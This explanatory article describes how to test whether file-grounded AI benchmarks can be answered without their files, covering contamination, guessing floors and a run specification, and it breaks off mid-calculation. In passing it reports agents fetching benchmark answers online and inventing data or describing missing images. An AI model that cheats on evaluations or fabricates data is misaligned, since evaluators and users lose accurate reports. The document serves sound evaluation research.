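# Testing whether file-grounded AI benchmarks can be answered without the files

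## What a file-grounded benchmark is meant to measure

A file-grounded benchmark is a set of test questions for AI models, each supplied with one or more files, such as a table, a document or a code repository, from which the model should work out the answer. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether language models can analyse material they are given. To check the benchmark itself, a tester can run a withheld-file ablation, asking the same model the same questions without the files, keeping everything else as close as possible to the normal run, and comparing the two scores. If the model still answers many questions correctly, its normal score partly reflects something other than work on the files.

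*InfiAgent-DABench* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces DAEval, a set of questions for testing data analysis. One typical question uses the file test_ave.csv, a table of passengers whose columns include SibSp (how many siblings and spouses travelled with the passenger), Parch (how many parents and children) and Fare. The model must add SibSp and Parch to make a new column, FamilySize, and then compute the Pearson correlation between FamilySize and Fare, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The instructions specify two decimal places and no other cleaning of the data. In the worked example, the model wrote a few lines of code that loaded the table, added the columns and printed 0.2051. Its final answer, 0.21, matched the answer key.

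People who use the benchmark infer from such a match that the model read the file and analysed it. This inference assumes that a model that had not used the file would almost always have been wrong. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DSGym*, a framework for testing data-science systems, call this a core assumption of current evaluation, and they found that models could answer a substantial share of the questions in three benchmarks without the files. The inference looks safe for the passenger question, since 0.21 appears nowhere in the question and hardly anyone could name it without a calculation. Some doubt remains, though, because SibSp and Parch are column names from the Titanic passenger list, a standard teaching dataset, and a model may have seen the table, or analyses of it, during training.

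### What an agent does with the file

Models usually take these tests as agents. An agent is a language model inside a program that runs the code the model writes and returns the output. In DSGym, the model labels each part of what it writes as reasoning, code or final answer. The program runs the code in an interactive Python session, which keeps variables between steps, inside an isolated container where the data files are read-only. The model reads the output and writes its next step, repeating this until it submits an answer. On an ordinary question, the first piece of code loads the table and prints a few rows to show the column names, and later code does the calculation. The record of the reasoning, code, tool calls and outputs is called the trace.

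Most of the file never passes through the model itself. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?*, introduced QRData, a benchmark whose tables average 15,219 rows. They compared agents with models that received the table as text, cut short if it was too long. GPT-4 answered 4.9% of the numerical questions correctly when it reasoned in words over the text, and 59.5% when it could run code. So for a question like the one about fares, the model uses the file by running code on it.

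The benchmark's designers want to measure data interaction, which means opening the file, computing on it and using the result to determine the answer. The last condition is easy to overlook. An agent can load a table, print its first five rows and then give an answer it would have given anyway.

### Four data-analysis benchmarks

Two other benchmarks closely resemble QRData and DAEval. The tasks in *DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2024) are modelled on published research, and those in *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) draw on the everyday work of analysts at Adyen, a payments company.

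| Benchmark | Size | Source of the data | Form of the answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRData | 411 questions, 195 tables | Two textbooks, an online course, five research datasets | 248 multiple-choice, 163 numerical | Match with the key; numbers may be off by 3% |
| DAEval | 257 public questions, 52 tables | Tables from the code-sharing site GitHub | One or more short values in a fixed format | Automatic exact match |
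| DiscoveryBench | 264 tasks from real research, 903 synthetic | Public research data; generated tables for the synthetic tasks | A hypothesis in free text | GPT-4 as judge, from 0 to 100 |
| DABstep | Over 450 tasks | Payment records, fee tables and manuals | A number, a list or a short phrase | Automatic match with small tolerances |

Where the data comes from affects how likely a model is to have seen it before. Of the four benchmarks, QRData carries the highest risk of this. It takes questions from open textbooks and teaching materials, and where a book used a table in an exercise, it adopts the exercise and its published solution. DiscoveryBench also starts from published findings and reproduces them in code, but it includes some hypotheses that the data support and the papers never reported.

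DAEval mixes old tables with new questions. GPT-4 wrote the questions from summaries of the files, and OpenAI's data-analysis agent supplied the answers. Hu and colleagues asked that agent each question three times and kept an answer only if it was the same every time. Human experts then reviewed the files, questions and answers, and 85% of the samples passed on every criterion. One criterion was that a question should require only data that the file contains. No criterion required that the question be impossible to answer without the file, although the benchmark's central inference depends on this.

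Egg and colleagues took more precautions. Their payments table holds more than 100,000 anonymised transactions, and they keep most of the answers secret. They also expanded 95 core questions into the full set by changing details such as the month or the merchant, so an agent that happens to be right about September still has to work out the answer for July. They said they wanted to limit lucky guesses and the recall of answers from training.

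The form of the answer matters as much as the origin of the data. The guessing floor is the accuracy a model can reach with no knowledge of the item, by choosing at random or always giving the most common answer. Random choice alone scores 38.1% on QRData's multiple-choice questions, while Liu and colleagues put the floor at zero for its numerical questions. In their comparison of GPT-4 with and without code, code raised accuracy on the numerical questions more than tenfold, as noted above. It made little difference on multiple choice, where GPT-4 scored 57.3% when it reasoned in words over the text of the table and 56.9% when it could run code. The table was available in some form both times, so the comparison does not test the effect of withholding it, but it suggests that many of the multiple-choice answers did not depend on careful computation.

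DiscoveryBench gives partial credit, and its scoring needs more explanation. A task might be to find out how socioeconomic status affects college completion for women compared with men. The correct hypothesis is that the effect is larger for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). GPT-4, as judge, splits the correct hypothesis and the model's hypothesis into sub-hypotheses, and splits each of those into a context (where the claim holds), a set of variables and a relationship between them. It pairs sub-hypotheses whose contexts agree, and the score is then

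score = F1(contexts) × average over the pairs of [F1(variables) × accuracy(relationship)]

F1 is a standard measure that is high only when the prediction covers the key and adds little that is wrong. Relationship accuracy is 100 for an exact match, 50 for a broader statement that includes the correct one, and 0 otherwise. Majumder and colleagues built each task by hiding one of the three elements and stating the others. When the relationship is hidden, the prompt supplies the context and the variables, so a model that restates them and guesses "stronger for women" may earn much of the score.

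### Right answers without the file

An ablation removes one component of a system to see what depended on it, and a withheld-file ablation removes the file. A model's with-file accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly with the file, and its no-file accuracy is the share it answers correctly without it. The absolute drop is with-file accuracy minus no-file accuracy, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by with-file accuracy. For example, a fall from 80% to 20% is an absolute drop of 60 points and a relative drop of 75%. A question counts as shortcut-solvable if models answer it correctly without its file more often than they would by guessing, so one correct answer from one model is not enough.

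A model can answer correctly without the file for several reasons. One is memorisation, which means recalling specific content from training data. For example, a model asked for the mean petal length in an attached copy of the iris dataset, a collection of flower measurements often used in statistics courses, might answer 3.76 centimetres because that figure appeared in its training data. Another reason is prior knowledge, which is more general. A model asked whether income rises or falls with years of schooling in an attached household survey might say that it rises, as it would for almost any survey.

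Pattern matching needs no knowledge of the subject. A model offered 10%, 20%, 50% and 47.3% picks 47.3% because it looks like the result of a calculation. In prompt leakage, the question, the file description or the column names already contain the answer. For example, a task might be to count the clinics when the description mentions "1,200 patients at 14 clinics". Finally, a model can be right by luck. If half the differences it is asked about are statistically significant, a model that always says "yes" will be right about half the time.

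These routes can lead to the same answer. A model may answer that women on the Titanic survived at a higher rate than men by recalling the table, or by drawing only on the story of the lifeboats.

Contamination is different in kind from these routes. It is the presence of benchmark questions, answers or their source material in a model's training data. Someone with access to that data could establish contamination by searching it, without running the model, whereas memorisation shows only in what the model can reproduce. A model may have trained on a page and retained nothing usable from it. If a model reproduces a dataset's values, they must have appeared somewhere in its training data, but that may have been in a tutorial written years before the benchmark existed.

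Discussions of benchmarks often conflate the two. Liu and colleagues tested whether models had memorised QRData using Min-K% Prob, which examines the words a model finds least likely in a text. If the text was in the training data, it should contain few words that the model finds very unlikely. They concluded that the dataset was unlikely to appear in the training data of the GPT models and Llama-2. This conclusion is about contamination, and it is probably narrow, because the wording of a benchmark item can be new to a model that has read the open textbook behind it. Egg and colleagues used two separate defences in DABstep. They kept the answers secret, which makes them less likely to enter training data, and varied the month and the merchant, which makes a remembered answer less useful.

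### Earlier tests with part of the input hidden

The withheld-file ablation is a partial-input baseline, the score a model gets when part of the input is hidden. Such baselines became common in language and vision research in the late 2010s. In visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers questions about a picture, researchers tested models on the question alone. A model that has learned that bananas are usually yellow does not need the photograph to give the colour of a banana. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal et al., 2017) addressed this problem.

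Natural language inference had a similar weakness. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The task makes no sense without the premise, but *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) showed that models could often pick the right label from the hypothesis alone. The first paper's "artifacts" are patterns of wording left by the people who wrote the hypotheses.

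The closest precedent for the withheld-file test comes from reading comprehension, where the passage serves as the file. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on versions of five popular datasets in which either the question or the passage carried no information. They assigned questions at random for passage-only tests and randomised the passage for question-only tests, rather than simply deleting text. In some question-only tests, they scattered the candidate answers through gibberish so the model could still choose among them.

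Each item in the Children's Book Test consists of twenty sentences from a story followed by a twenty-first with a word missing. When the missing word was a verb, a model given only the question scored 55.7%, while the same kind of model given the whole story scored 52.5%. SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, was much harder to answer without the passage, with an F1 score of 4.0% for the question alone and 79.1% with the passage included. Kaushik and Lipton noted that part of this gap comes from the format, because a model had to answer by selecting a stretch of the passage. A present-day language model can write any answer, so a low question-only score from 2018 doesn't show that it would also score low.

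Kaushik and Lipton recommended that every new dataset come with scores for models tested without the question and without the passage. They worried that authors had little reason to comply, since reviewers might prefer a dataset paper that left out an unfavourable result.

Their models also differed from today's because each learned from the dataset under test, so a high partial-input score pointed mainly to regularities in that dataset. A general-purpose language model has already learned from a large part of the public web and can use that knowledge to answer without the file. DiscoveryBench includes a no-data baseline, NoDataGuess, in which the model sees the dataset's description and the goal but not the data. Majumder and colleagues described it as a measure of how far models had memorised published work, but sound prior knowledge of sociology or economics would also raise the score.

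## Setting up the run without files

Deleting a file still leaves the model with a good deal of information about it. In the prompt that Nie and colleagues use for data-analysis tasks, the question comes with a description of the dataset, the path to its folder, rules for formatting the answer and an instruction to load the data with Python. A model that answers correctly from what remains may have recognised the dataset by name, found the answer in the description or picked the most likely option. A single no-file score does not show which of these happened, so the tester has to decide how much else to remove.

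### What to remove

Each row of the table describes a possible condition, which removes everything the row above removes and one more thing. The last column gives the most likely reasons for any further drop in accuracy.

| Condition | What the tester removes | What a further fall points to |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | Nothing | |
| No contents | The data in the file | Use of the data |
| No name | Also the file name, the folder path and the benchmark's name | Recognition of a known dataset or benchmark by its label |
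| No columns | Also the column names | Recognition from the columns, or prior knowledge of how the named quantities relate |
| No description | Also the account of what the data are and where they come from | Prompt leakage, or recognition of the study |
| No options | Also the answer options | Elimination of implausible options, or luck |

Suppose the file is boston_housing.csv, an old table of house prices common in statistics courses, and the question asks whether RM (rooms per dwelling) or LSTAT (a measure of poverty) correlates more strongly with the median price. Without the contents, a model can still recognise the file name and recall that the answer is LSTAT. Removing the name may change nothing, because RM and LSTAT identify the table almost as well. So if removing one clue leaves the score unchanged, that clue may still have been useful, since the remaining ones may have made up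 for it. To find out whether the name is enough, the tester can remove every clue and then restore only the name.

Column names often appear in the question too, and the tester then has to replace them with neutral labels such as "column A". The tester should also run the reworded question once with a file whose columns have the same labels, because a question that has become unclear would also lower the score. Removing the options from a four-option question reduces the expected score from guessing from 25% to about zero, so part of the drop comes from losing lucky guesses. Some questions make no sense without their options, such as a QRData item that asks which cause-and-effect relationship is more likely.

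Most audits can run the no-contents condition on the whole benchmark and then try the lower rows only on the questions that models still answer, which takes fewer runs than testing every row on every question.

A tester can also replace the file instead of removing it. For vision models, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used blank images, wrong images from the same field and images from an unrelated field. The equivalents for a table would be a file with headers and no rows, a table on a similar subject and a table on an unrelated one. A wrong table lets the agent's code run without an error. But the agent may then calculate a wrong answer when it could have given the correct one from memory, which would make the question seem more dependent on its file than it is, so plain removal is better for the main run.

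### Closing other routes to the data

An agent that can run code does not need the attached file if it can get the same data elsewhere. The prompt from Nie and colleagues recommends scikit-learn and statsmodels, two Python libraries that include teaching datasets. An agent asked for a mean from a missing iris table can load iris from scikit-learn in one line and calculate the answer exactly. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the question does not need its data. Other libraries, such as seaborn, download well-known tables on request and keep a local copy. The safest remedy is to delete the bundled datasets from the environment for both runs, so that the runs still differ only in the attached file.

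Earlier runs can also leave copies of the data behind. If both conditions share a Python session, the table may still be in memory. Nie and colleagues prevent this by starting a fresh container for every attempt. A tester still has to disconnect the whole data folder, because benchmarks such as DAEval use one table for several questions, and the folder for one question may hold the data for another.

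Of the ways an agent can get answers without the files, researchers have measured web search best. If an agent finds the dataset or the answer key online, no-file accuracy rises and the drop from removing the files shrinks. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) named this problem search-time contamination, which occurs when an agent's search returns material derived from the test itself, such as a page with the question and its answer.

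Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks and logged every page the agents retrieved. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 hard questions from experts; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The researchers counted a question as contaminated if the address of a retrieved page contained both "huggingface", the name of a site that hosts datasets, and the name of the benchmark. The rate was about 3.4% on HLE, 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. This count can be too low because it misses copies on other sites, or too high because "hle" also occurs in words such as "athlete".

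Agents did better on the contaminated HLE questions than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The effect on whole benchmarks was modest. Switching off search altogether had a much larger effect. Sonar Deep Research, the most elaborate of the three agents, scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it. Much of that gain probably comes from ordinary research, but some may come from copies of the questions on other sites, since scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when the agents could use only pages older than the benchmark.

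Other benchmarks have leaked more widely. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, a set of exam questions that many revision sites reproduce, it retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 19% at the step where it found an answer and 79% one step later. But finding answers does not always raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

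In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gained from benchmark pages and local answer files by blocking access to both during BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Agents-A1's score fell from 63.4% to 58.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell only from 71.3% to 70.8%.

Disabling the search tool is not enough when an agent can run commands. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from a research centre at NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that found unintended solutions to test tasks. In one example, GPT-5 used curl, a command-line download program, to fetch the answer to a security puzzle from an online write-up. NIST found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3 on the 40 tasks of Cybench, a security benchmark. CyberScoop reported that models had also searched for solutions in tests by the UK's AI Security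 Institute. A tester should therefore cut the container's network connection. If the benchmark needs the web, the tester has to filter addresses and search queries and then read the traces. NIST recommends using AI tools to read them, because spot checks can miss rare behaviour.

### What to tell the model

The tester can omit the file without telling the model, tell the model that the file is missing and ask for a guess, or give it permission to decline. The most detailed evidence on this choice comes from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study that asked models about images without attaching them.

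Asadi and colleagues began with 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and gave the models no images. One question, for example, asked what fracture was visible in an X-ray. On average, every model they tested described the missing image more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. Gemini-3-Pro, for instance, gave a car's number plate as BYR 3342. They call this the mirage effect, and a run in which the model gets no image and no warning that it is missing "mirage mode".

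They then ran four models in mirage mode on six benchmarks: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Google's Gemini Pro, 2.5 and 3. Three were general: MMMU-Pro, with questions from academic subjects, and the video benchmarks Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The others were medical or biological: VQA-RAD on radiology, MicroVQA on microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM on expert medicine. The prompts did not change, so the models still received instructions to answer from the image. For each model and benchmark, Asadi and colleagues computed

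mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

The share of accuracy a model keeps without the images is 100% minus the relative drop. On average, the models kept 70–80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

These figures include lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD's yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them would get a mirage score of 67%. The results also vary more than the averages suggest. Asadi and colleagues state that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the further accuracy that images added, which would put every mirage score above 50%. But their counts for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA (335 of 1,042 correct, or 32%, without images and 68.8% with them) give a mirage score of 47%, though the counts may come from a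 separate run. Even so, 32% is well above the 20% expected from random choice among five options.

To see whether a warning matters, Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks with two added sentences saying that the image was missing and asking for its best guess and a reason. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better in mirage mode, without the warning, in 23 of 30 subject categories and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model unaware that the image is missing uses hidden regularities that it does not use when it guesses openly. That is possible, but they tested only one model, and the added sentences also asked for a written reason and contradicted the earlier instruction to answer from the image. Whatever the cause, a "best guess" run alone can understate how many questions models can answer without the file.

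Gemini-3-Pro scored higher in mirage mode on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, so the ladder removes the benchmark's name along with the file name.

A silent run, in which the prompt doesn't mention that the files are missing, works less well with agents. An agent that tries to open a missing table gets an error message within a step or two, and one of the agents in the DSGym audit then searched its directory for the file. The error reveals that the file is missing, so the run is no longer silent. A tester could prevent this by switching off code execution, but that changes another important setting. It is better to run the silent condition with code available, add a run in which the model must answer, and report the two separately.

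Allowing the model to decline tests whether it can detect that evidence is missing, but it can also lower accuracy. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that two of ten models scored over ten points higher on questions without evidence when the prompt required an answer.

### How far text alone can go

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, to exploit the wording of questions. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, the model beat all the large multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

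Like Kaushik and Lipton's question-only models, this model learned from the benchmark being tested, so its score is only weak evidence that models without that training use the same patterns.

Asadi and colleagues proposed a cleaning method called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that need the image. The tester runs every candidate model in mirage mode, deletes each question that any model answers correctly, and tests all the models with images on the remaining questions. The tester can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training set, then delete any remaining questions that this model can answer.

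Applying B-Clean without the optional step to GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

Chance alone would cause much of this deletion. If three models choose independently at random among five options, at least one is right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). The method also keeps the questions whose wording misled all the models. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing on what remained of MicroVQA, even with the images. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute, or comparing them with the scores of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

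### Scoring refusals and invented data

A refusal should count as a wrong answer in no-file accuracy, and the tester should also report the number of refusals. If a model declines 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right, its no-file accuracy is 30%. Leaving out the refusals would give 75% and make the benchmark look much easier to answer without files than it is. But the refusals do not show that those 60 questions need their files, because a cautious model may decline a question it could have answered. The run with a forced answer helps to test whether they do.

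When a file is missing, some agents make up data, analyse it and report the result instead of answering from memory or refusing. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) examined 1,275 responses from a flight-search agent and found five with wholly invented tables. In all five, the agent had never received the table it needed, which is the same situation that withholding a file creates.

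*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was pooling the results of published feeding trials but could not read the numbers from one source because they were in images. The agent assumed a baseline weight, filled in the group averages in its code, and reported effect sizes with p-values. Someone who read only the final report would have taken this for ordinary analysis.

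The tester should score such an answer against the key like any other, because a correct one still means the model reached it without the file. The tester should also flag the answer so that nobody later mistakes the calculation for data interaction. The flag should cover any data values the agent typed into its code, because it takes further work to tell whether the agent invented or remembered them.

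Scoring without an answer key can almost completely hide the drop in answer quality when the files are removed. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a metric that compares each answer with passages from a rulebook. One model scored 0.668 when given the passages and 0.657 without them, although its answers without them misstated obligations and cited nothing.

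Sorting refusals from answers usually requires another model as judge. Asadi and colleagues used GPT-5, but their instruction grouped mentions of a missing image with any expression of doubt. A tester should separate the two, because a hesitant answer is still an answer. It also helps to check the judge against human labels, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* did. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead labels a model's behaviour by comparing its responses with and without the image. This would not work for short numerical answers, because two runs that both return 0.21 match whether or not the model used the file when it had it.

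### Models, repeated runs and settings

Both runs need the same set of several models, because models differ greatly in what they have memorized. When Pang and colleagues gave models BrowseComp questions with no web or file access, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them, while a group of smaller open-weight models averaged 1.5%. An audit that used only the smaller models would have missed most of the problem, and weak models also fail for reasons unrelated to the file. Nie and colleagues used five frontier models and called a question shortcut-solvable if at least three answered it correctly without the file. A benchmark that looked sound with the models of 2025 needs a new test when stronger ones appear.

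One run per question is too few, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. At that setting, Hu, Wang and Zhou got identical text from repeated runs on only 5–30% of items. Across three runs, the verdict changed on 3.1% of items for one model and 8.3% for another.

Repeated runs do not remove lucky guesses, because a model that favours option B for no good reason may choose B every time. Shuffling the options between runs exposes this bias, and using models from different developers helps somewhat.

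The remaining settings should match across conditions. Asadi and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning effort to high with images and medium without, because high effort sometimes led to endless output when the image was missing. They saw no significant difference between the two settings on the datasets they checked, but using one setting throughout would have made that check unnecessary. An output limit that is too low can also produce empty responses, which in a no-file run are easy to mistake for failures caused by the missing file. Hu, Wang and Zhou got ten empty responses from one model with a limit of 768 tokens (word fragments), and they raised it to 4,096.

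### A specification to copy

The following plan suits a benchmark of questions about tables. The numbers of models and runs are reasonable minimums.

1. **Materials.** Fix the version of the questions, files, answer key and scoring program before the first run.
2. **Models.** Use at least five strong current models from three or more developers. Record their exact versions and the dates of the runs.
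3. **Environment.** Start a fresh container for every attempt. Keep Python available, cut the network connection, disable search tools and delete datasets that come with software libraries. Do this in every condition.
4. **Settings.** Use the same temperature, reasoning effort, step limit, time limit and output limit throughout. Run each question three times per model and condition, and shuffle any answer options between runs.
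5. **Normal run.** Supply the file and the benchmark's usual prompt.
6. **Silent no-file run.** Disconnect the whole data folder and leave the prompt unchanged, including the file name, column names, description and options.
7. **Forced-answer run.** Repeat the silent run with this addition to the prompt: "The data file for this question is unavailable. Give your best answer in the required format."
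8. **Ladder.** Take the questions that at least three models answered correctly in most of their attempts in either no-file run. Remove the file and benchmark names, then the column names, the description and the options, with a new run after each removal.
9. **Scoring.** Label each response as correct, wrong, refused or unusable, and count only the first as correct. Flag data values that the agent typed into its code. Have a person check at least 100 of the labels.
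10. **Optional abstention run.** Tell the model that it may decline, and report the result separately from the other no-file scores.
11. **Records.** Publish the prompts, settings and results for each question. Publish the traces too, unless they would reveal a secret answer key.

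## Computing the drop in accuracy

Let a₁ be with-file accuracy, a₀ no-file accuracy and g the guessing floor, each written as a share between 0 and 1. In these symbols, the two drops defined earlier and a third measure are:

absolute drop = a₁ − a₀

relative drop = (a₁ − a₀) ÷ a₁

share of above-floor accuracy retained = (a₀ − g) ÷ (a₁ − g)

The absolute drop depends on the model's accuracy with the file, since a model that scores 30% with the file cannot lose more than 30 points. Dividing by a₁ corrects for this. But neither drop accounts for lucky guesses, which raise no-file accuracy even on questions that nobody could answer without the file. The last formula subtracts the floor from both scores and compares what is left.

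All three cases in this table are invented.

| Invented case | a₁ | a₀ | g | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Above-floor accuracy retained | Above-floor accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 70% | 40% | 25% | 30 points | 43% | 33% | 67% |
| Two options | 75% | 55% | 50% | 20 points | 27% | 20% | 80% |
| Numerical answers | 90% | 12% | about 0% | 78 points | 87% | 13% | 87% |

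The two-option questions depend on their files much less than the four-option ones when measured by relative drop, but more once the floor is subtracted. Guessing would score 50% on the two-option questions, so the model beat guessing by 25 points with the file and by only 5 without it. For numerical answers the floor is close to zero, so the relative drop nearly equals the share of above-floor accuracy lost. The mirage score that Asadi and colleagues use doesn't correct for guessing either, and it would be 73% for the two-option questions.

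The correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, which gives k = (a − g) ÷ (1 − g). *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity, called chance-adjusted accuracy, to compare models across eight benchmarks. Dividing the no-file k by the with-file k gives the retained share, because 1 − g cancels. In the four-option case, k is 60% with the file and 20% without it.

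A model can have partial knowledge of an answer. If it always rules out two wrong options of four and guesses between the others, it will be right half the time, and by the formula it will appear to know a third of the answers. So k is better read as an amount of knowledge than as a count of known answers.

The retained share is unreliable when a₁ is close to the floor. If a model scores 28% with the file and 27% without it on four-option questions, it retains 67% of its above-floor accuracy, but a no-file score of 26% would halve that to 33%. The tester should then report only the two accuracies, because the model could hardly do the task even with the file.

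Refusals can push a model's score below the floor, which is the score expected from guessing on every question. A model that declines 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40 will score about 10%, below the floor of 25%, so its retained share will be negative. When refusals are common, the forced-answer run is therefore the better source for a₀ in this formula.

### Choosing the guessing floor

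For random choice, the floor of a question with n options is 1/n, and the floor of a benchmark is the average of these values over its questions. Averaging the numbers of options first gives the wrong result. For example, ten questions with two options and ten with five have a floor of 35%, but dividing 1 by the average of 3.5 options gives 29%. If the correct answer is a set of options, the tester has to count the possible sets. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, includes questions with eight valid answer sets. Its random baseline picks one of the eight, which gives a floor of 12.5%.

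Always giving the most common answer can score higher than guessing at random. Suppose "yes" is correct for 65 of 100 yes/no questions, and a model scores 80% with the files and 65% without them. If the floor is 50%, the expected score from random guessing, the model retains half of its above-floor accuracy without the files. If the floor is 65%, the score from always answering "yes", it retains none.

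In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) report both floors for VSTAT, a set of 1,500 questions about changes over the course of a video, such as which cup ends up hiding a ball. Random choice scores 26.1, and always giving the most common answer scores 37.8. Humans scored 90.5. Of the models tested, only Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.0 Flash beat the higher floor, and the top score was 44.4. Most of the other models scored above 26.1, so they would have looked better than chance if compared only with random choice.

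The two floors differ partly because they cover different questions. Yu and colleagues calculated the random floor only for multiple-choice questions, while their other floor also covers questions with numerical answers, where guessing can earn partial credit. The scoring rule, mean relative accuracy, compares the answer's error with ten limits, from 50% of the true value down to 5%, and gives a tenth of a point for each limit the error is below. If the answers to a set of counting questions are mostly between 3 and 5, always answering 4 earns full credit when the true count is 4, 0.6 when it is 5 and 0.4 when it is 3. Even with exact matching, the floor for numerical questions can be well above zero if, for example, many of them ask how many values are missing from a column and the answer is usually none.

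Yu and colleagues found the most common answer separately for each type of question, since a typical count is below 10 while a success rate can be anything up to 100. This is sensible, but each group needs to be reasonably large. If coin tosses set the answers to ten yes/no questions, the more common answer will be right about 62% of the time on average, because the tosses usually don't split evenly. The floor is also demanding because the tester finds the most common answer by looking at the answer key, which the model cannot do. A model that reaches this floor without the file may therefore have been doing something other than repeating one answer. It would be safest to report both floors and call a benchmark answerable without its files only if no-file accuracy exceeds the higher one.

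When a scoring rule is too complicated for a formula, the tester can measure the floor by running a program that guesses. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, includes a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. Over a hundred sessions, the script's average overall score was 31.31. *CogArena* also tightened, replaced or dropped criteria that random responses had met too easily in an earlier run. DiscoveryBench would benefit from a similar test, using a program that repeats whatever the prompt states and picks a relationship at random.

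Mixing answer formats distorts the overall drop even when each floor is right. For the two-option and numerical cases in the table above, a benchmark with 80 two-option questions and 20 numerical ones has a with-file accuracy of 78%, a no-file accuracy of 46% and a relative drop of 41%. With 20 two-option questions and 80 numerical ones, the relative drop is 76%, even though the model and the kinds of question are the same. The retained share changes much less, from 17% to 14%.

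QRData, for example, mixes multiple-choice questions, which have a floor of 38.1%, with numerical questions, which have a floor of about zero. Weighting these by the number of each gives an overall floor of 23%. A no-file score of 23% could therefore come entirely from lucky guesses, or from real shortcuts on the numerical questions combined with refusals on the rest. Separate results for each format would distinguish the two cases.

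### Comparing the two runs question by question

Both runs use the same questions, so each question has a pair of results. Here is an invented set of 100 four-option questions with the same accuracies as the first case above.

| | Right without the file | Wrong without the file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the file | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| Wrong with the file | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

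The absolute drop is 70 − 40 = 30 points, or equivalently 36 − 6 = 30, because the questions with the same result in both runs cancel out. To find out how precise this figure is, one can treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, does. Each question gets a difference d, its score with the file minus its score without it. Here d is 1 for 36 questions, −1 for 6 and 0 for 58. With d̄ as the average difference and n as the number of questions, the standard error is

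SE = √[Σ(d − d̄)² ÷ (n(n − 1))]

The sum of squared deviations from the mean is 42 − 100 × 0.30² = 33, so the standard error is √(33 ÷ 9,900) = 0.058, or about 5.8 points. (Dividing by n² instead of n(n − 1) gives 5.7.) A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 30-point drop, from about 19 to 41 points.

Treating the runs as two unrelated samples would give a larger standard error, √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100), or 6.7 points. Pairing reduces the error because some questions are easier than others in both runs, and taking the difference for each question removes that shared variation.

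McNemar's test asks whether the drop could be due to chance. It uses only the 42 questions whose result changed. If the file made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and one would expect about 21 each way. The test statistic is

(36 − 6)² ÷ (36 + 6) = 21.4

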